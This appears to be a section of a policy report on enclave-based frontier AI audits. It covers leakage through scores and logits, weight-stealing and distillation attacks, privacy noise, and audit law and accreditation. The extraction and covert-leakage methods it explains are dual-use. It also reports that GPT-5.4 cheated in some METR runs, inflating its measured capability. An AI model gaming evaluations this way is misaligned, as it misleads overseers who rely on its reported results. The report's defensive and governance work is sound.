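Most of the other layers of defense require few resources. An auditor can demand a tokenizer that hides its memory access, full calculation, current firmware and revocation lists, and answers returned in one padded file. None of these stops an interposer. The remaining defense is to control who can physically reach the server, which is expensive.

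ANSSI recommends that users who face a hostile administrator run enclaves on dedicated hardware instead of shared infrastructure. This makes sense for a company protecting its own data, because it can keep the server in its own building. An audit involves two parties with secrets to protect but only one server, so at least one party has to rely on someone else to physically secure it.

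## What leaks through the results an audit may release

Even an enclave that withstood every attack would have to release a result, and that result carries information about the model and the questions. If there are $N$ possible results, the released one carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. On a test of 500 questions, each marked right or wrong, the score can take 501 values, so it carries at most $\log_2 501$, or about 9 bits. A list of which questions the model got right carries up to 500 bits.

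These are upper limits. An auditor who already expects a score of about 410 learns much less than 9 bits from seeing 412. The 9-bit limit depends on the enclave accepting only a whole number from 0 to 500. If it accepted a decimal in the standard 64-bit format, hidden scoring code could use those bits to carry other information.

At nine bits per run, leaking 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 125 billion runs, so stealing them directly is impractical. But leaking the 256-bit key that decrypts the weights would take only 29 runs, so the enclave has to keep that key where neither party's code can read it.

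### Two scores that reveal one answer

Suppose the parties agree that only total scores may leave the enclave. The auditor runs 500 questions and gets a score of 412, then drops one question and gets 411. If the model answers the same way each time, it must have answered the dropped question correctly. Privacy researchers call this differencing. A minimum test size does not prevent it, because both tests are large. The auditor could repeat this for every question and reconstruct the question-by-question results that were supposed to stay inside the enclave.

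A developer that sees the scores can use the same method to learn what a secret test contains. It submits its model, then a version trained to fail every chemistry question. If the score drops from 412 to 371, the test contains at least 41 chemistry questions. Any limit on runs therefore has to cover the developer's model versions as well as the auditor's questions.

### When internal signals outweigh the model

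Audits that read a model's internals can release far more data. A hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192 represents each token as 8,192 numbers between layers. At 2 bytes per number, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, and the activations from all the layers take up 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes, per token. The activations for about 107,000 tokens therefore take up as much space as the weights.

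The table gives upper limits for a 500-question test of this model, with answers of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities.

| What leaves the enclave | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5% | 4.4 bits |
| Exact score | 9 bits |
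| Right or wrong for each question | 500 bits |
| Text of the answers | 1.1 megabytes |
| All logits | 128 gigabytes |
| Activations from every layer | 655 gigabytes |

An auditor who captures activations from 107,000 tokens has as many numbers as the model has weights, but may still be unable to reconstruct the weights. Each number gives an equation with the weights as unknowns. Many of these equations are nearly redundant, because similar texts produce similar activations, and nobody has a general method for solving equations this complicated. However, someone who only wants a model that behaves similarly doesn't need the exact weights.

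*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the volume of data released can be a misleading guide to how much capability leaks. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, then tried to transfer that gain to the untrained model using different kinds of output. Logits for only the highest-ranked tokens transferred 12% of the gain, and full logits transferred 56%. The trained model's written solutions transferred 96%, although text takes up only about 17 bits per token, compared with about 300 kilobytes per token for this model's full logits. The copy started from the same base model as the trained one, which makes copying easier than it would be for most outsiders.

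An egress pipeline like the one in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* can count bytes more easily than anything else, but a byte limit could block harmless activations and let the most useful text through.

### Recovering the weights themselves

In 2024, researchers took part of a commercial model's weights through its public API. The attack by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploits the shape of the final layer, which computes

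$$z = W h$$

where $h$ is the list of activations that enters the layer, $W$ is the layer's matrix of weights, and $z$ is the list of logits. The vocabulary is much larger than the width, so the lists of logits vary in only as many independent ways as $h$ has numbers. An attacker collects lists until new ones are just combinations of earlier ones, and the number needed reveals the width. A standard decomposition then gives $W$, except that its columns are mixed together in an unknown way.

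OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it let customers add a bias to chosen tokens. The researchers used this bias to push four new tokens into the top five with each query, which let them reconstruct the full lists of logits. They extracted the final layer of OpenAI's ada model for $4 and of babbage for $12. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they found only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

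OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it past the final layer, which in the invented model would hold about 1 billion of the 70 billion parameters. But an auditor who receives full logits doesn't need the workaround. Slightly more than 8,192 lists of logits would be enough, and about nine 1,000-token answers contain that many. If the auditor also has the activations that enter the final layer, they can solve for $W$ itself, without the mixing.

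The low-dimensional structure extends beyond the final layer. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) generated a response to one prompt by combining a model's logits on unrelated and even nonsensical prompts. The logits could therefore reveal information about other subjects even if auditors may ask only about the audit's subject. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that an algorithm can learn a close imitation of any model with this structure from its logits, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. This guarantee is theoretical, and a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use in practice.

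Work on recovering weights from deeper layers is less advanced. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers the weights of simplified attention models from their outputs, but according to its impact statement, the result has no immediate implications.

### Copying what a model can do

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on commercial AI services, separates exact extraction from functional imitation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on another model's outputs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British security think tank RUSI, likewise treats "model theft" and "capability reconstruction" as separate risks of outside audits.

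Imitation, also called distillation, needs only text, but usually a lot of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes Chinese companies taking billions of tokens. An audit with 10,000 answers would supply about 1/1,600 as many exchanges as Anthropic reported. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier gets, so an audit would be a poor way to copy a whole model.

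Copying a narrower skill takes less data. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) used 10,000 questions, about the size of a large audit. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini returned answers and short summaries, but not its full reasoning. They trained another model to write plausible reasoning that fitted those answers, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the result. Llama scored 52.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 16.4% when trained on the answers and summaries alone. Some of the improvement probably came from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, because the model that wrote the reasoning had learned from it.

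Developers guard the real reasoning more closely. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than models trained on summaries. In the company's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Protecting the reasoning puts developers at odds with auditors who want to read it for signs of test awareness.

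An enclave does not protect against distillation. In the campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators got the protected reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking any encryption or entering any database. A double-blind audit could make distillation harder to catch, because OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists detection among the company's defences, and a developer that cannot see an auditor's prompts has much less evidence for detecting it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by 90–99%, but a developer would have to check that any such protection still works inside an enclave.

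### From results back to the questions

The results can also expose the auditor's questions to anyone else who sees them, including a developer that inspects them before release.

Of the results an audit may release, activations reveal the most about the auditor's questions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) finds that different prompts produce different activations, so a set of activations corresponds to exactly one text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the remaining difficulty is computing that text efficiently. The search requires the model, which the developer has, so an auditor should treat a file of activations like a readable copy of the questions.

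Logits reveal less, but they can still leak much of the input. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) recovered prompts from a model's next-token probabilities, often closely and sometimes word for word. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used only the top 20 logits to predict details of the input that the model had not been asked about, more accurately than chance.

A score alone reveals very little about questions that nobody else has seen. But if a developer suspects that the auditor is reusing a public benchmark, it can run the benchmark itself and compare the scores. An exact match on 500 questions would be strong evidence of reuse, especially if the scores also matched for a second model.

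### Controls on what leaves

Releasing only totals is the simplest egress control. It cuts the information that the 500-question test can release from 500 bits to 9, but the auditor can no longer spot a question with a wrong answer key or see whether the 88 failures are scattered or all concern one topic. Separate totals for each topic would help show where the failures fall, but would also reveal to the developer what the test covers.

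Rounding hides most small differences. To the nearest 5%, scores of 411 and 412 out of 500 both become 80%. But 413 becomes 85%, so an auditor could add questions with known answers until the total is just below that cutoff, and the published score would then show whether the model answered the next question correctly. Rounding also hides rare failures, since three dangerous answers out of 500 would appear as 0%.

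A query limit caps total leakage over many runs. It should count the results that leave the enclave, because limiting the questions that run inside would harm the audit for little benefit. If a model fails dangerously once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor has only a 39% chance of seeing the failure in 500 attempts and needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The limit also has to carry over from one audit to the next, or two auditors could pool their results. Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers on a public API can get around such limits with multiple accounts. This should be easier to prevent in an audit, where the developer knows who is taking part.

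Delaying results stops an attacker from using each answer to choose the next query. One of the slower attacks on APIs like OpenAI's relies on this to adjust the logit bias step by step. Delay would not stop an attack that collects logits from random prompts, and it would severely hinder live red-teaming.

Under review, someone inspects each result before it leaves. A developer acting as reviewer may be able to recover the questions from the activations, and could block a finding because it is embarrassing. A neutral reviewer avoids both problems but must be able to recognise a leak. Software can help with deliberately hidden messages. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking a model's text against a trusted rerun leaves less than 0.5% of the capacity to smuggle data out.

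Another safeguard, with less overhead, is to log everything that leaves the enclave. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a system for private AI services that releases data only after logging its exact contents, recipient and stated reason. The user can inspect the log, and the provider cannot secretly alter it. On an H100, CORDE added about 0.5% to the time for agent tasks. The log does not prevent leaks, and a reader might not recognise one in a coded message. But it can prove afterwards what left, which would deter an auditor or developer that cares about its reputation.

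### Noise with a guarantee

Differencing works because the scores are exact. Differential privacy, on which the standard text is Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, adds random noise and gives a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single entry. A program $A$ satisfies it if, for any two sets of data $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one entry, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

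$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the two cases harder to tell apart. The Laplace mechanism achieves this by adding noise whose average size is the largest change one entry can make, divided by $\varepsilon$ (Gaboardi, 2016, *Introduction to Differential Privacy*). One question changes a test score by at most 1, so with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the noise shifts the score by an average of two questions, up or down.

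Suppose someone already knows 499 of the 500 results and considers either outcome equally likely for the last one. An exact score would tell them the last result for certain, but the noisy score can make them at most 62% sure. Each new score with fresh noise reveals a little more, and the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. After ten such scores, the total is 5 and the limit on certainty rises to 99%. The parties therefore have to agree in advance on a total, often called a privacy budget, and stop releasing scores when they reach it.

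This makes an ordinary score only slightly less accurate. An average error of two questions in 500 is 0.4 percentage points, while chance variation in which 500 questions the auditor chose typically shifts a score of 82% by about 1.7 points.

The noise can ruin an audit that looks for rare failures. With the same noise, a model that never failed would appear to have three or more failures 11% of the time, and a model with three real failures would appear to have none equally often. No auditor could accept that chance of missing them if the three failures were answers explaining how to make a nerve agent. University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* lists as a challenge that differential privacy hides the contribution of small groups "by design", and rare failures are a very small group. A larger test helps because the noise stays the same size as the number of failures grows,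 so thirty failures in 5,000 questions would be hard to miss.

Differential privacy protects single results but not the model's general abilities, which the test is meant to measure. It is also poorly suited to activations, because noise would have to be added to thousands of numbers per token. Carlini and colleagues note that enough noise in the logits would stop their attack but could make the model less useful. Tlaie and Farrell therefore treat differential privacy as one safeguard to combine with enclaves, physical security and contracts. Parties who want to check a vendor's claims can use *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST.

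### Who reads the dangerous answers?

Some of the model's answers are harmful in themselves. Letting only the auditor read the answers, as in the Gemini pilot, protects the questions, but it leaves dangerous text on the auditor's computers and prevents the developer from examining the failures it would need to fix.

The parties could instead have a model inside the enclave grade the answers and release only the grades. Nobody would then handle the dangerous text, but the parties would have no way to check the grader. As a compromise, a few vetted people could read a random sample of the answers in a controlled room, along with every answer the grader rates as severe.

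To fix a failure, the developer needs to know what went wrong, but not necessarily the exact test question. Using invented data, Shiina and colleagues had an AI agent inside the enclave investigate how a secret had leaked and write the provider a report that left out the secret. In an audit, a similar agent might report that the model gives usable synthesis steps when a request is presented as fiction. The developer could write its own tests from that description. The report would need checking before release, because a language model can misjudge a failure or quote too much of the question.

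### Evidence without the test

Readers of an audit also want proof, and the most convincing proof is usually a test question and the model's answer. But publishing the question can make it unreliable for future audits, because later models may train on it.

An auditor can limit this loss by committing to the test before the run. They combine each question with its own random number, hash the result, and publish the list of hashes. The random numbers prevent a developer from guessing a question and checking the guess against the list. After the run, the auditor reveals, say, 5 of the 500 questions with their random numbers, and anyone can confirm that these were in the original test. The five should be chosen by public lottery, since an auditor who picked them could show only the best questions or the worst answers. Each release of five questions uses up 1% of the test.

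Five random questions will almost certainly miss a rare failure. To demonstrate one, the auditor can write a new question that triggers the same behaviour and publish it if that is safe. Anyone with access to the model can then try the new question, while the original stays secret. This works only until the developer fixes the problem, so a second auditor should confirm the finding before then, ideally by rerunning the secret test in another enclave.

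Readers may also want to know whether a public service is still running the model that failed. If the service offers no attestation, its outputs can give some indication. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how to recognise a model without seeing its weights, by treating the structure that Carlini and colleagues exploited as a signature. Where an API returns only text, LLMmap, a method covered in *From Models to Services*, can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight questions. Neither method gives evidence as strong as a matching hash, but people outside the audit can use both.

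The parties should agree on how to handle a severe failure before the test begins, while neither knows the result. They could agree, for example, to add noise to ordinary scores before releasing them, but to send any answer above a set level of danger in full to two named people, one from each side. The developer's representative would then see a few of the secret questions, and the auditor would have to retire them.

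## How test results enter audit standards and law

By December 2026, Illinois had become the first US state to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers, and six companies had promised the White House that they would hire an auditor by the end of the month. Public summaries of these commitments do not mention enclaves, so a test result from an enclave has no special legal standing. It could gain some if regulators or audit standards bodies accepted attestation as evidence of what an auditor tested.

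### Legal duties and public promises

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", such as testing for dangerous capabilities. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes how developers can meet those duties. Companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", according to Hurel and colleagues. Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safety measures.

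Under the Code, "appropriate" access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code does not specify how much access an evaluator should get in each case (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

This vagueness may allow pilots to influence what regulation requires, because the state of the art changes with practice. Once one developer has safely let an outsider read activations inside an enclave, its rivals will find it harder to argue that they can offer only text answers.

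Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) makes audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the yearly audits begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

Lawyers describe the audit differently. Morrison Foerster calls it a safety audit of frontier models, while Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describe an audit of the developer's compliance with the act. A compliance auditor might mostly read documents and never test the model.

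Enclaves could still help a compliance auditor. According to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*, developers must publish a safety framework that covers third-party evaluations, so the auditor may have to check that an evaluation took place as the framework describes. A signed attestation record would be better evidence than a letter from the developer, and the auditor could verify it without seeing the weights or the questions.

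The act also sets rules for retaining and publishing audit results. The retention rules could conflict with enclave designs that delete everything at shutdown, so the parties would have to export the required records first. An agreement to release only a pass or fail result might also break the publication rules.

California and New York have no such audit requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists the main duties under their laws as transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. Other states could follow easily, because the Illinois act closely tracks the definitions and thresholds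 in the two earlier laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump published the accord, a set of promises signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed in December. By 31 December they are to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

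These auditors may have little use for a double-blind test. The planned controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor checking this would mainly need the developer's internal logs.

| Text | Status | What it requires on outside audits | Enclaves or accreditation of auditors |
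|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, tied to duties in the AI Act | Appropriate access for independent evaluators | Neither appears in Hurel and colleagues' account of the Code |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Neither appears in LegiScan's summary, which does mention rules on access |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, enacted December 2025 | No yearly audit | Neither appears among the duties that Crowell & Moring list |
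| California SB 53 | Law, enacted September 2025 | No yearly audit | Neither appears among the duties that Crowell & Moring list |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | Neither appears among the commitments that Stan lists |

A summary can omit details, so the last column is weaker evidence of silence than the full legal texts would be.

### Who could accredit an auditor?

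Accreditation is a formal finding by an outside body that an auditor is competent and independent. In an August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, said that accreditation standards for AI assessors were at an early stage. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), a white paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, proposes a permanent role for third-party overseers but leaves accreditation, conflicts of interest, market concentration and liability as open questions. The firm discloses an interest in the proposal.

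National accreditation bodies are one candidate. Britain's UKAS already assesses testing laboratories against international standards, and NIST accredits laboratories to test cryptographic products. Checking certificates and signing keys is similar work, but these bodies know much less about whether a set of questions can reveal a dangerous ability in a language model.

A regulator could oversee AI auditors. Under the EU AI Act, officially designated "notified bodies" assess some high-risk AI systems, but Hurel and colleagues describe the duties for general-purpose models as a separate layer. In US accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers and inspects the firms that audit listed companies. A similar board for AI could bar auditors who depend too heavily on one developer, but creating one would require a new law.

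The Frontier Model Forum has the most technical knowledge, but it would be choosing the auditors of its own members. An association of evaluators would avoid that conflict, though its members would have a commercial interest in keeping out new competitors. The most sensible arrangement is probably for an accreditation body to test auditors' technical skill and a regulator to police their independence.

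An auditor who relies on attestation needs skills that an ordinary AI evaluator may lack. The accrediting body could test them with a practical exam. It would give the auditor a batch of attestation reports, one valid and the others faulty in ways that attackers could exploit:

- a report signed with a key that the manufacturer has revoked
- a replayed report with an old random number
- a report from a machine with outdated firmware
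- a valid processor report paired with a GPU report from another computer
- a report whose hash matches a published program that contains a hidden remote login

An auditor who accepts any of the first four has a faulty checking procedure. The fifth tests whether anyone has read the code. Manufacturers often revoke keys and fix firmware, so auditors would have to retake the exam regularly.

Accreditation would also have to cover the auditor's security. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show that they can handle sensitive access before they receive it, and Hurel and colleagues suggest a mandatory assessment of their "security posture". With an enclave, the auditor has less to protect because it never holds the weights, but activations or dangerous answers may still reach the auditor's computers.

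The accrediting body would need a rule for results that later prove unreliable. If researchers break the security of a type of processor in March, somebody has to decide whether an audit that ran on it in January is still valid. Accountants withdraw an opinion when they learn that the evidence behind it was false. An AI auditor would need the same duty, along with a record of the hardware and firmware used for every result. The body would also have to inspect the site that hosts the enclave, because a skilled auditor can't make up for a server that the developer's staff are free to open.

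### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that would give the Code's wording practical meaning. Each level combines access to the model with information about it.

- **AL1** gives black-box access and minimal information. They match it to "best practice" and suggest it for minor updates or models that pose little systemic risk.
- **AL2** gives grey-box access, such as log-probabilities, and substantial information. They match it to "the state of the art" and suggest it when a release brings a significant jump in capability.
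- **AL3** gives white-box access and comprehensive information. They match it to "more innovative" processes and suggest it for step changes in capability, or when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

Confidential computing belongs mainly at AL3. Charnock and colleagues also suggest AL3 wherever privacy-preserving tools can support white-box methods, so a working enclave would itself be a reason to grant deeper access.

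An enclave audit might not qualify as AL3 under every definition. Charnock and colleagues define white-box access by what the evaluator can do, such as reading activations and gradients or fine-tuning the model. An enclave could allow all of this. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels, but their description of AL3 includes access to the weights and training data themselves, which an enclave is designed to prevent. A standard would need to specify whether AL3 requires seeing the weights or only using them. Using them is enough for most tests, and developers are much more likely to agree to it.

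Charnock and colleagues think privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale. Newer benchmarks have largely resolved the efficiency concern for enclaves, at least for models that fit on one server. The burden is still a concern, and they give the example of an enclave test that required all parties to be online at the same time.

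That burden matters because evaluators often get little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. If the developer's lawyers took three days to approve the evaluation code, the evaluators would lose most of a working week. AL3 access for five days could produce a weaker audit than AL1 access for a month, so a standard should set a minimum time for each access level, counted from when the enclave is ready.

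### The RUSI matrix

In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues published a matrix of the security risks of access. It rates each combination of access type and risk category as low, medium or high. The number of access types is six in the summary, seven in the main text and eight in the table, because the table separates training data from evaluation data. Besides the seven risk categories, the table has an eighth column for weaponisation, which they treat as a possible outcome of the other risks. The ratings draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

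A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. Sending prompts to a model, for example, is rated a high risk for jailbreaks and a medium risk for model theft, and reading the model's internals is rated a high risk for theft. Changing those internals has the worst ratings overall, with four high risks, including sabotage of the model and access that continues after the audit should have ended.

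Hurel and colleagues include enclaves in the list of safeguards accompanying their risk matrix, as a way to prevent model theft and accidental exposure. They make the developer responsible for providing them. That choice follows from the matrix, which covers the dangers that evaluators create for developers. It has no category for the risk that a developer reads the auditor's questions, which is half of the case for a double-blind evaluation. Anyone using the matrix to design an audit would need to add that risk and make someone other than the developer responsible for the safeguard.

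The matrix also puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row. That makes sense if the auditor receives a copy of the model. With an enclave, the auditor could receive a few activations but no weights, so the risk of theft would be much lower than the matrix suggests.

Fine-tuning could benefit even more. The auditor could alter a temporary copy of the model inside an enclave that then destroys the copy. This would protect the original from sabotage and end the auditor's access on time. Hurel and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and their table of safeguards has no row for sabotage.

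They call the ratings "indicative rather than conclusive" and ask for data from real evaluations to refine them. Pilots could supply that data by reporting attempted attacks, near misses and failed safeguards.

### How much assurance?

AVERI, which tested Gemini in the 2026 pilot, grades the strength of an audit's conclusions. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous verification that can withstand deception. Hurel and colleagues cite the paper's finding that "minimum access" has no agreed meaning.

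An auditor might have full white-box access to a model but little assurance that it is the one customers use, because the developer controls the attestation. Attestation could help most at the highest assurance levels, where the auditor can't rely on the developer's word for anything. But at those levels the auditor has to treat the host as potentially hostile, and ANSSI concluded that current enclaves are weakest against a hostile host.

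Fifteen of the 20 governance mechanisms in Ansari's *Beyond Training* are already built on commercial products, so Ansari labels them "currently deployable". Ansari warns that this label means the technology is available, not that a regulator can depend on it. The paper's threats include a company that subverts attestation or lies about which model it is running. Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A standard that copied the readiness labels without the threats would give regulators false confidence.

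### Have the pilots influenced any standard?

No published standard for AI audits is known to rest on results from an enclave pilot. The clearest documented influence of such pilots is on proposals. Charnock and colleagues cite the 2024 rehearsal as evidence that enclaves are promising and that they require everyone to be online at once. Hurel and colleagues took up Charnock and colleagues' three access levels four months after they were published. A proposal for interpreting the EU Code therefore reflects a practical lesson from one pilot, but the Code itself does not.

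NIST has not named a standard that its research with OpenMined will contribute to, or given a date for a draft. The partnership could still matter a great deal, because contracts and laws often incorporate NIST's voluntary standards.

The Frontier Model Forum's report came out a year before the Gemini pilot and does not mention enclaves. It lists "secure testing environments for dangerous capabilities" among the remaining work. It also recommends that assessors receive only the minimum information they need, a rule that an enclave could enforce automatically.

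OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is also meant to inform national and international standards. It recommends private or newly written questions to avoid contamination, but does not mention enclaves, attestation or accreditation. An auditor could follow all its advice and still send those private questions to OpenAI in readable form.

The playbook is more useful on what makes a score meaningful. It calls for evaluators to state the claim they are testing, the exact system, the budget and their checks for misleading results. When the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw results suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some of its successful runs, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

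METR's correction shows a risk in releasing only totals from an enclave. The hardware would have signed the 13-hour figure, and nobody outside could have discovered the cheating, so this kind of audit needs people who can read the model's work.

Test results also depend on the token budget. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% in a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills. Confidential mode can add to the bill, and it can also slow the machine, so an auditor with a fixed number of hours gets fewer tokens and may underestimate what the model can do. The auditor can avoid this by fixing the token budget in advance.

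### What a pilot would have to report

No single source sets out what an enclave pilot should publish to support a standard, so the following list draws on OpenAI's advice on reporting, Hurel and colleagues' security controls, Ansari's threat model, and the gaps in the existing pilots and benchmarks.

| Item | What the pilot should publish | What it would let a standards body decide |
|---|---|---|
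| Test | The claim, model version, settings, token budget, number of questions and checks for misleading results | Whether the result supports the claim |
| Paired timings | Repeated runs of the same job with confidential mode on and off, in seconds as well as percentages | How much time and money to require |
| Threat model | Which parties might be hostile, what each can physically reach, and which attacks are out of scope | Which audits the design suits |
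| Roles | Who owned the model, hosted the machine, wrote the software, checked the attestation, paid, and wrote the report | Whether the auditor was independent |
| Attestation evidence | Signed reports for the processor and GPUs, expected hashes, source code, firmware versions and the date of the revocation list | Whether outsiders can repeat the check |
| Leakage tests | What attackers tried, with what access and for how long, including successful attempts | Which safeguards to make compulsory |
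| Output rules | What could leave, what did leave, the number of runs and who approved each release | Where to set limits on results |
| Staff hours | Hours of engineering, legal, security and code review, plus the days from first request to first run | Whether smaller auditors could afford it |

The Gemini pilot's report covers most of the roles and part of the attestation, but has no timings, leakage tests or staff hours.

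The timings are the easiest item to add. One pair of timings can't distinguish a 1% overhead from a 3% one, given the variation Asad and Grunseid found between runs. Five pairs would reduce the uncertainty to roughly one percentage point and take little extra work once the machine is ready. For an audit that reads internals, the pilot should also time the same test with the auditor's tools switched off, so that readers can separate the slowdown caused by the tools from that caused by the enclave.

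Leakage tests need more planning. The host's own engineers may not try very hard to break into the machine, so an outside team should attack it too. A report that nobody broke in is of little use unless it also states what access the attackers had and how many hours they spent. If two people fail to break in after an afternoon, that is much weaker evidence of security than if a team fails after a month with a circuit board attached to the memory.

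Staff hours are the item partners are most likely to leave out, because they look like an internal matter. Yet they could determine whether audits of this kind spread. If the first test takes 2,000 hours and the second takes 100, most of the work is needed only once, and a standard could reasonably require enclaves. If every new model takes another 2,000 hours, only governments and very large firms could audit this way.

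Some of this information is sensitive. Details of a successful attack should stay private until the host fixes the flaw, and a developer may not want to reveal its settings. The pilot could give the full record to an accrediting body and publish a summary that lists every omission.

### Objections to a standard

A standard could keep approving weak hardware long after an attack on it is published, because committees take years to revise standards. For example, a rule written in early 2025 that accepted any fully updated Intel TDX machine would have accepted machines vulnerable to the TEE.fail attack.

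The usual remedy is for the standard to name the protection required instead of the product, with a separate list of accepted hardware that a technical body can change within days. Yearly audits like those in Illinois would give each approval an expiry date. But if the standard requires protection from a host with physical access, no current enclave qualifies by itself, so every audit also needs a guarded site. This would make the standard expensive to follow, but dropping the requirement to save money would hide the enclaves' weakness to physical attacks.

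A second worry is market power. Large cloud companies already own confidential GPUs and secure buildings, and some also develop frontier models. If the rules required both the GPUs and the buildings, a developer such as Google could easily host its own audits, while a small auditor would have to rent from a company it might one day audit. NVIDIA makes the GPUs, helps to verify them, and has signed the White House accord as a company that will itself hire an auditor.

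Open evidence formats would let any host compete and any auditor check the result with free software. A shared public facility could serve auditors that have no data centre. Neither would end the dependence on a few chip makers, since a neutral host still has to buy its processors and GPUs from them.

An attested result could also make a shallow test look rigorous. A developer might advertise that its model passed a "hardware-verified audit" of 50 easy questions, and few customers would ask how hard the questions were. To prevent this, a standard could require one statement confirming that the agreed test ran on the stated model, and a second, signed by a named auditor, explaining what the test can and cannot detect. The auditor would be professionally liable for the second statement, and the developer could not quote the first without it.

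None of this gives anyone the right to run a test. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic had limited the model to selected US organisations, but it had let the institute test the previous version under a similar restriction. Ticong found no explanation for the change.

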